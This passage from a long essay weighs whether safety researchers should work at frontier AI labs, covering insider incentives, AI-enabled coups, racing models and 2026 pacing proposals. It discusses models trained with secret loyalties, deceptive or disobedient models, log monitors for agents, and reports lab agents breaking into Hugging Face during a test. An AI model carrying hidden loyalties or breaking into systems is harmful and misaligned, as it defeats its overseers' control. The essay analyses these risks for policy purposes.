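Elmore's supporters could answer that the job changes what people do more than what they believe. A researcher might grow more frightened every year and still find a reason to keep building, such as the fear of a less responsible competitor. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because calm and frightened employees would both count as corrupted. A fairer test would be what people do when safety and the company's interests conflict. Someone who has delayed a profitable release, or lost a promotion by objecting to one, has given outsiders some reason to trust her judgement.

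Nobody in this debate is free of personal pressures, because campaigners have friends and incomes to consider too. A person who works for a group that wants to pause AI would find it painful to conclude that AI is fairly safe, and Coxon became famous overnight by saying the opposite. The pressures on campaigners are much smaller than those on AI company staff, though, since protest groups don't make their employees millionaires.

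A researcher who takes Elmore's warning seriously could also try to protect herself before joining by writing down what would make her resign, giving the list to a friend outside the industry, and arranging to give away most of her shares. The list would help only if it were specific, because her idea of recklessness may slowly change. "I will leave if the company releases a model that failed its own safety test" would be much harder to explain away than "I will leave if the company becomes reckless."

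The claim that safety work excuses scaling is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models are usually better at doing what users intend, and that both companies hope such models will work out how to make their successors safe. On that view, a company can present almost any increase in capability as a step towards safety. If the view is correct, scaling needs no excuse. A sceptic would want to see a safety problem slow a company down. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's break-ins, which counts in their favour. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

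Elmore's argument has little relevance to a capabilities researcher who never meant to reform anything. It also applies less to lawyers and recruiters, who may own shares and make friends at work too, because the company rarely relies on their opinion of whether a model is safe. The argument is more useful to someone considering a job offer than to someone who has been at a lab for five years. If the job has distorted the longtime employee's judgement, she can't rely on that judgement to decide whether to leave, and would do better to ask people who have never worked there.

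### Seizing power takes many hands

Both of these arguments assume that the danger comes from AI that its makers can't control or don't understand. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry instead that even perfectly obedient AI could concentrate power. In the past, people trying to seize power needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and sometimes too few agreed. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, partly because the commanders of an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament.

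Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Somebody at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the government later relies on, including military ones. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion and hacking to outmanoeuvre everybody else. They want AI companies to audit their models for hidden loyalties and to share access to the strongest ones, and they want governments to buy AI from several suppliers. Their advice is mostly for institutions, but it suggests an argument about employees:

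1. Seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and they have sometimes prevented it by refusing.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of those people.
3. Until AI can also do the work of the labs' own staff, anyone who wants to misuse it will need some of them to help.
4. So those employees should be ready to refuse, and should use their influence before they lose it.

Refusal can be useful even though obedience has been far more common in history. Most soldiers follow orders, and plenty of coups succeed. Lab employees might be no braver, especially if their employer asked for something that looked like ordinary engineering. But someone who needs fifty people to take power has to worry that one of them will go to the newspapers, and that worry alone may stop him. He has less to worry about if he needs only three, because he can choose them for their loyalty.

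Coxon thinks employees already have this kind of influence. He said at Stanford that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" because they want to avoid a mass exodus of staff, according to NDTV. He offered no evidence, and some executives may sincerely want to slow down. If he is right, employees' bosses fear losing them but have found that talking about safety is enough to keep them.

Altman's worry about unelected companies also applies to their employees. A few hundred engineers who could veto whatever a government does with AI would hold a great deal of power without having been elected. The argument for refusing is most persuasive when an employee is asked to do something that no legitimate government could openly order, such as building a hidden loyalty into a military system, and much weaker when she simply dislikes a lawful policy.

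Unlike the argument from risk, this one gives conscientious employees a reason to stay. If they all resign, the company will have to rely on people who object less, and those people will be doing the work when somebody asks for a hidden loyalty. An employee who leaves alone uses up her influence all at once. A large group that threatens to leave together might win concessions, but only while the company still needs its members. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents still often needed a person's help with longer tasks, so staff had real bargaining power. They will have less each year if the companies succeed in automating their own research.

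The employees who matter most here may be support staff rather than the best-known researchers. Anyone trying to build a secret loyalty into a model would have to get it past the people who prepare the training data and test the finished model. Someone who wanted private use of the strongest system would need help from the security engineers who control access to it, and perhaps from a lawyer willing to approve the arrangement. These employees can easily tell themselves that the dangers of AI are someone else's responsibility. But a security engineer who is asked to give one executive unlogged access to the company's best model may be the only person able to refuse.

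## The view that staff should work for safety from inside

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic ten months before Coxon resigned, already believing much of what later led Coxon to leave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, where he studied the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 he explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on the constitution that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave.

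### Granting the critics almost everything

Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could well be the company responsible. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He also knows of no developer with an adequate plan. He describes the plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. Relying on AI systems is risky because their work will become harder and harder for people to check, and some of the systems may be working against their overseers.

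He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify the gamble at present. He argues that even someone who only wanted those benefits for herself would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learned to build superintelligence more safely. The only defence he takes seriously is that somebody else would build it anyway. He supports "capability restraint", meaning coordination and enforcement to stop everyone from building it until they understand it far better.

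His reasoning for taking the job anyway runs roughly like this:

1. If Anthropic shut down by itself, other companies would carry on.
2. So a person who wants to reduce the danger should ask what her own work would change.
3. Some jobs at a frontier company reduce the danger by more than they add to it.
4. Taking such a job is morally permissible, even if the company as a whole does harm.
5. So she may take such a job.

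Some decision theorists would dispute the step from 1 to 2. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma and reason in similar ways, they will tend to make similar choices, so perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. Carlsmith answers in a footnote that some competitors intend to continue whatever Anthropic or anyone else does. That is a fair reason not to shut down alone, but it doesn't justify refusing to promise to stop if the others stop, and Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready to join efforts of that kind. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

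He believes, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. He warns that this thought experiment can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Many of its safety researchers would presumably be doing safety research elsewhere.

But Carlsmith says the company's overall effect is "not a decisive crux" for whether he should work there. He writes in another footnote that an employee by default strengthens whatever direction her institution is already going in, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. Her own work can outweigh this. Suppose a company raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. One of its researchers finds a way to catch deceptive models, which lowers the chance by 0.01 points, while the revenue and prestige she brings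 in raise it by 0.001 points. Her employment then makes the world safer overall, even though the company is still harmful. But nobody can measure these quantities, and the researcher will be tempted to overestimate her own contribution.

Premise 4 has the least support. Carlsmith raises the possibility that working for a harmful institution is wrong even when it does good, but he doesn't settle it. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work where they do, including Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Ethan Perez. This is weak evidence, because whether people like Hubinger should work there is the very point critics dispute, and people tend to judge their friends leniently.

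An employee who works for safety from inside may be like a fire-safety engineer at a chemical plant that its owners should never have built next to a town. The residents would like the plant to close, but while it runs they would much rather she kept the sprinklers working. Hardly anyone would call her complicit, but people might if the owners used her safety certificate to get permission to double the plant's size.

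Carlsmith also admits that his drafting work won't help with AI systems that disobey their constitutions, which may account for most of the danger from misaligned AI. But he thinks an AI could also cause a disaster by following badly written instructions, and that the constitution could affect how easily people misuse AI to seize power. He therefore has a plausible case that his work reduces the danger, and he treats that as a reason to try the job and find out.

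One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that Carlsmith lobby for an international treaty instead. His essay contains part of an answer, which is that a treaty would allow more time for safety research that somebody has to do, and that people inside the labs can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger. This leaves open whether he in particular would achieve more as a lobbyist, and he chose not to discuss his alternatives in public.

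### The colleagues who agreed with Coxon and stayed

Hubinger and Marks gave much shorter explanations in September 2026. Axios reported that Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Marks ended his thread by saying that he works on safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

Marks also wrote that the plan, "insofar as there is" one, relies on AI systems to align their successors, which is much the same plan that Carlsmith calls nowhere near good enough. Hubinger and Marks can agree with him and still defend working from inside, as long as they think the plan would be worse without them. That is easier to believe than that the plan is good enough, but it is also harder for anyone else to check.

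In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, wrote that he found these replies more shocking than the resignation. But they also made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss as the belief of one disgruntled former employee, because the head of alignment research had just agreed with him.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's warning passed 100 million views within days, while a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. He lists public support from Anthropic researchers as one difference, but gives more weight to timing, because many Americans had turned against AI data centres by the time Coxon posted. He also points out that a huge audience doesn't make a claim any truer. Still, employees who stay can evidently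 help those who leave by supporting them publicly, as long as they are free to speak.

### Which jobs, and at which company

Carlsmith's argument covers only jobs that reduce the danger, and most jobs at a frontier lab don't. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tries to identify those that do. It recommends considering work on alignment, governance, the company's safety policies, and security against model theft. It advises against nearly all other roles, including capabilities research, sales, recruitment and communications, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

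Most staff mainly help their employer to grow, and so bring dangerous systems closer. A security engineer probably does good even at an irresponsible company, because a model could be even more dangerous if stolen, but a press officer there probably doesn't. Policy staff fall in between, since they may improve a law while also helping their employer to write the rules that govern it.

In the review, 80,000 Hours thought that people who fine-tune a finished model do less to speed up AI than people who train larger ones. This is less true now. Since 2024, labs have made their models far better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training. An engineer who takes a job in "post-training" because it sounds harmless may now be working on the main source of new capabilities.

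80,000 Hours isn't quite a neutral party either. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith's former employer, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The review discloses this, and its verdict of "it's complicated" isn't a clear endorsement of working at frontier AI companies.

It also advises people who worry about catastrophe to prefer companies that share the worry. Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, gives a reason to consider companies that don't. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a rushed and careless developer with only ten employees who take misalignment seriously. They have almost no computing power and little political capital, so their measures must use few resources and must not annoy their colleagues, who would otherwise undo them. He thinks they could still substantially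 reduce the risk by gathering evidence of danger, installing basic safeguards and doing alignment research.

Ten people might, for example, write software that reads the logs of the company's AI agents and flags suspicious behaviour. If nobody had been reading the logs, this would be a large improvement. But most useful safeguards inconvenience other people. Once the software flags an agent, somebody has to interrupt a colleague's project to investigate. At a careless company the colleague may object and get their way, so the ten would be better at discovering problems than at stopping them.

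If Shlegeris is right, an eleventh safety researcher at such a company could do far more good than one more at Anthropic, which already employs many. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the field's talent, and says he is "biting the bullet" by adding to that concentration. He thinks his own work is better done there. Safety researchers who don't think that about their work have a reason to consider less attractive employers, including governments.

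### Staying on conditions

Other writers accept that insiders can do good, but don't trust them to notice when they have stopped doing so. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years of alignment work, asks in *Principles for the AGI Race* what he would have done as a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Many scientists joined the project to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear that Hitler wouldn't get one, but most of his colleagues carried on.

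Saunders proposes eight rules meant to protect people even when their judgement is wrong or their colleagues have misled them. He says people who make dangerous decisions should seek the widest legitimate authority they can, and involve at least some people who have no money or power at stake. They should impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He wouldn't accept benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms, since the estimates could easily be off by more than that, but ten times might be enough.

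Four of Saunders's rules apply to anyone who justifies a harmful act by saying that it is better for the world if they win. He says they should write down in advance when they would stop racing, keep checking how close their rivals really are, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. He suggests that an AI lab that stopped racing could keep its staff working on making its existing models more reliable instead of building more intelligent ones. He also advises against giving power to people whom nobody can hold to account.

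Most of these rules are for companies. The remaining one is for individuals, who should notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles. Saunders thinks the safest default is then to leave. His warning signs include bad decisions that nobody corrects and being "kept in the dark about important information". The second sign is hard to use because an employee can't easily notice what nobody shows her. In a reply to readers of *Principles for the AGI Race*, he also admitted that he had left the part about widening accountability under-defined.

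Saunders began working out the principles only when OpenAI was already debating its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangers trigger which safeguards or a halt. Later he wrote them down before reading Anthropic's position on a California safety bill, and was glad he had, because he could see clearly where his principles conflicted with that position. Someone who reads her employer's reasons first will find it harder to work out what she would have thought without them.

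A further condition is that insiders tell the public what they think. Lovkush, in *When would you leave Anthropic?*, argues that lab employees who fear a catastrophe must regularly publish their red lines and say whether they would leave. Some in the AI safety movement go further and want every insider who would prefer a halt to say so openly, and outsiders to be sceptical of the motives of anyone who joins a lab and keeps quiet. Governments look to the labs' scientists to learn how serious the danger is, so silence can suggest that the experts are content to race. An agreement to stop is also more likely if the people who want one know how many others do.

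An insider might object that such statements make managers see safety staff as troublemakers, so she would lose the influence she stayed for. Some safety researchers sincerely think a halt is unworkable or premature, and a norm enforced through suspicion could push them to say more than they believe. The norm is fair only if people can meet it by stating their real views, including the view that a halt would be a mistake.

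Carlsmith easily meets this standard. Marks comes close, since he wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed the July letter. Hubinger described the danger in his reply to Coxon but didn't say what he wanted anyone to do about it.

### Independence, endorsement and when to go

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he started. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Most applicants have much less bargaining power than a well-known philosopher, but they can still ask for similar terms.

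Permission to publish doesn't fully protect a researcher's independence, because researchers may avoid awkward questions from the start, leaving the company nothing to censor. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to take on.

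Money can have the same effect. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares when his work on Claude might one day lead him to conclude that releasing it was unsafe. Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. He might still want to avoid that loss, and he acknowledged that some risk to his judgement remained.

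Outsiders may also take Carlsmith's presence at Anthropic as an endorsement of the company. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that describing OpenAI and Anthropic as places to work on safety makes both look more careful than they have been, and criticizes 80,000 Hours for not warning applicants. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to limit this effect by stating how little of Anthropic's conduct he endorsed. Readers of the long essay will understand that, but a politician who hears only that a prominent critic of the AI race has joined Anthropic may conclude that he approves of much of what the company does.

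Perhaps the hardest problem is that insiders have not agreed on when to leave. Carlsmith says he would admit a mistake and go, but doesn't say what would convince him. If each worried employee decides alone when to quit, they will leave one at a time, and the company can replace them as they go.

A conditional commitment, meaning a promise to act only if others do the same, could bring them together. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop capabilities work for a set number of months once enough employees at every frontier lab have signed. Signatories could take a sabbatical or do other work, which would let them keep their bargaining power. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised?* points out that people lose this power when they resign. The pledge's weakness is that nobody would have to stop if the staff of a single lab refused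 to sign.

### Three conditions for leaving

Until a pledge like that succeeds, an employee has to set her own conditions. Suppose a safety researcher called Ruth joins a frontier lab, and gives a friend outside the industry a signed page with three promises on it:

- I will leave if the company releases a model without a safeguard that its safety framework requires.
- I will leave if the company holds back one of my findings about a danger for more than six months.
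- I will leave if I spend more than half my time, for six months, on making models more capable.

Ruth's promise about safeguards depends on the company's framework, which the company can rewrite, so she should attach a copy of the version in force on the day she joined. The word "releases" is also too narrow, because a promise about products on sale would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. She could add any model the company runs with internet access. When a breach comes, her managers will probably say that the missing safeguard was unnecessary, and they may be right. Ruth is badly placed to judge, so she should name in advance an independent expert to decide.

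Ruth's promise about findings can conflict with security, since the company may have an excellent reason to hold back a paper that would help someone make a weapon. But if she makes an exception for security, her managers can cite it every time they want to withhold a finding. She would do better to promise to leave if they won't let her share a finding with anyone outside the company, not even a government institute that tests AI models. She could still keep that promise by never studying anything they would want to hide, so twice a year she should tell her friend which projects she has dropped because she expected trouble.

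Ruth can keep a diary of how she spends her time, but she will have to decide which work counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A rough test is to count work as capabilities work if the product team would have asked for it anyway. Her manager will probably say that any change in her duties will last only until the next launch. The six-month limit helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

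All three promises need a deadline, or Ruth will be tempted to delay keeping them for money. If a breach comes six weeks before she receives her next instalment of shares, she will want to wait six weeks, and after that there will be another instalment. She could promise to hand in her notice within 30 days of a breach. She could also agree with her friend that changes to the page take effect only after six months, so that she can correct a foolish promise but not escape one in the week it applies.

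Ruth may also have a better reason than money to stay: if the company drops a safeguard, she can sensibly think that it needs her more than ever, as Shlegeris's ten insiders show. But she could think the same after every later breach, so she should also write down what would justify staying after one, for example that the company restores the safeguard within 60 days because her team asked for it. If the company refuses, she can no longer say that her team can protect anyone from that danger.

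## The companies' argument for staying at the front

Ruth's page of promises makes sense only if it is worth having a careful company at the frontier in the first place. She could keep all her promises and still spend years helping a company that made the race faster. The companies' own case for competing goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one company builds it.
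2. How dangerous it will be depends on how carefully its developers work, and some are more careful than others.
3. A company can do the most useful safety research, and influence its rivals and governments, only if it has frontier models and the revenue to pay for them.
4. So a careful company should keep up with the frontier.

### Why a careful company would compete

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest version of this argument. He thinks the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed, because developers change them when they add safeguards or hold a model back. He hoped Anthropic would improve the odds for the whole industry through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost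 always become much more interested in the practice.

For example, in September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and within hours Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported. Altman would probably have paid less attention to the head of a small safety charity. But Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the labs have since given evaluators less access than "employee-like" suggests, partly to protect their trade secrets.

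The companies also say they need strong models to study. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI's leaders sought far more computing power because they saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence how advanced AI affects the world.

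Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, so defenders need powerful models to find the weaknesses first. He adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a stronger model that a lab trains for defence may also carry out the next attack.

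The companies also cite competition with China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. This is a reason for some democratic country to stay ahead, but not for any particular American company to lead. If Anthropic fell three months behind OpenAI, the United States would not lose ground to China. A company that cites China as a reason to keep up with a rival in the same city also has to explain why it can't trust that rival.

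Every lab can make a similar argument. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the blogger Alberto jokes that xAI exists to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. He is exaggerating, but if four labs all keep up because each thinks it is the most careful, at least three of them are wrong about that.

The argument also supports less than the companies sometimes claim. A researcher whose best model is three months behind the frontier can still study nearly all the same failures. Amodei says that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic has reportedly gone further. In a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin attributes to the company the remark that "you can't do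 safety from second place". If that were true, only the leading lab's safety team could do useful work.

### Whether a lead buys safety

The companies assume that a leader can be careful without losing its lead. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of a race that we can use to test this assumption.

Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety level. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as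 a disaster.

Suppose North has a skill of 0.7, South has 0.5, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If both took full precautions, North would win safely and score 1, and South would score 0.5. But South could overtake North and score almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. North would then have to cut its own safety to stay ahead, which would lead South to cut again.

Neither team has reason to cut safety further once North's is 0.4 and South's is 0.2. South could still win by cutting slightly more, but it would score just under 0.2. If it lets North win, it scores 0.2, because it has a 0.4 chance of an outcome worth 0.5. So North wins with a 60% chance of disaster, and both teams do worse than if neither had cut anything.

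In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1:

| North's lead | Enmity (*e*) | North's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

A bigger lead makes disaster less likely here, as the companies assume. Doubling North's lead cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. This works even if North's values are no better than South's. Reducing enmity also works, and in the last row it removes the danger without any change in the lead.

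In the model, a careful company also has reason to worry about joining the race. When North is 0.4 ahead of South, the chance of disaster is 20%. If East joins 0.1 behind North, with the same enmity of 0.5, North lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though East never wins.

If East's enmity were 0.1, it would not do this harm, because it would rather let a careful North win than cut corners to overtake it. East does the harm because it cares about who holds power afterwards as well as about safety. If it cared only about safety, it would never choose to be more careless itself, even if it thought North was careless.

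The model differs from real races in important ways. It has a single winner and assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI perfectly safe. Its teams can't negotiate, and no government can regulate them. They also can't learn from one another, so the model leaves out Amodei's main hope, that one company will develop a good safeguard and the others will copy it.

Actual leads are also short. The top American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months, according to Amodei's estimates in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September he thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. A US lab that used its whole lead over China for safety work would usually gain a year at most, and it would lose its lead over the other US labs much sooner.

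A lead improves safety only if the company that holds it is willing to slow down. Anthropic did so when it delayed its next big training run, and OpenAI did so when it paused training of its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But rivals are close most of the time, and that is when a company that thinks it can do good only from the front will be least willing to slow down.

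### Whether it has to be a race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the companies are in an arms race. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 TIME essay, she compares them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who is also on the ice. But if the ice breaks, he falls in too, so getting ahead of Bob may be worth nothing to him.

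Whether a careful company should race depends on whether racing makes its rival hurry. Suppose a careful company that races would build AI with a 12% chance of catastrophe, its rival would build AI with an 18% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful company drops back, its rival might take enough time to bring its own risk down to 10%. Everyone would then be safer, even though the less careful company won. But if the rival kept hurrying because it feared another competitor, the risk would be 18%, and the careful company should have stayed in the race.

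A lab can also slow down without stopping everything. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes cases where researchers agree to leave one dangerous kind of system alone until they are confident it is safe. A lab could agree to that and keep selling its existing products.

In April 2026, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei found it so hard to coordinate, given that all four call AI a huge and imminent risk. They run or help to run most of the companies concerned and could discuss it together. By mid-September all four had publicly backed a slower pace, which makes it harder to believe that only the others' indifference held each of them back.

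### The paradox of competitive altruism

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team working on its research infrastructure, and quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He thinks its leaders are sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem.

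If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and so does compromising on safety to protect its lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. He recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up AI progress, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

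This reasoning also gives the company an incentive to think badly of its competitors, since it justifies its own speed by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. Zarkesh describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Suppose OpenAI makes a sacrifice for safety. An Anthropic employee could conclude that OpenAI is more trustworthy than she thought, but then she would have less reason to do her own job. She could instead look for a commercial motive, and she will usually find one, because most of a company's actions benefit it in some way.

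In the racing model, this is a company whose enmity toward its rivals grows because it needs a reason to race. Coxon, who also worked at Anthropic, noticed something similar and complained of "excessive paranoia" there. Staff at OpenAI presumably face the same temptation when they judge Anthropic.

People can be right to distrust someone even when they have an incentive to. An Anthropic employee can cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence against OpenAI, though she would also have to count the incidents at her own company, which Amodei calls similar but less severe.

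Zarkesh goes further and says that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the answers of better ones. This is plausible, but nobody can check how fast the others would have gone over the past five years without Anthropic. He also gives the company a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices.

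Amodei promises that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. In his response to the essay, thezvi says he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice this in time. If Zarkesh is right about the pressures on the company's judgement, outsiders have good reason to want someone else to decide whether it stops.

### Slowing down if others do

By autumn 2026, the people arguing for staying at the front were also saying that frontier development was moving too fast. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

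Six days later, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said pacing doesn't mean halting training. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details "need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

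On 29 September, the leaders of six technology companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* explains that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that nobody can enforce it in court. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also described to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. Late in November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities.

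In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its main speed limit: for 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next one, except for safety work.

The companies broadly say that they will slow down if others do. But this commitment requires nothing of a company until the others act, so several companies can sincerely make it while all of them carry on at full speed. The companies have to agree on what counts as slowing down before the commitment can change anything.

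On 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI published its own training figures as a first step, though Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

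Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and companies can improve a model greatly in later stages. OpenAI did so from 2023 to late 2025, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and might seem weaker than it was. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity but prefer other ways of pacing.

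The measure also treats companies unequally. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this lowers their perplexity per token, so a crude limit would stop Anthropic sooner.

Zarkesh had called OpenAI's disclosure an olive branch and worried that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against any shared limit. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in return published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit. Publishing the figures was a better response than Zarkesh had feared. Anthropic's objections may be sound even though they also suit its interests, and Zarkesh himself had said that OpenAI might favour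 perplexity for competitive reasons.

Publishing such figures without agreeing on a limit carries some risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger in their model grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is close behind the leader has more reason to skimp on safety.

Somebody also has to check that companies keep their promises. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground ones because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes. Similarly, a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is running an existing model for users. Inspectors would have to work inside the companies, so it matters that the labs have not given their evaluators the full access they promised.

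Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products normally look like a cartel. Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that his plan would protect Anthropic from newcomers who couldn't afford to comply. Amodei proposes to exempt smaller companies, but any newcomer that caught up would then face the rules. Still, if the frontier labs are right about the risks, the AI race harms the public, unlike a price war between petrol stations. It would be safer for a public agency to set the limits than for the companies to do so in private.

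China is the hardest obstacle to a slowdown. Amodei wants the US to slow down while tightening its controls on the chips China can buy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Chinese have some reason to be suspicious, given the chip controls.

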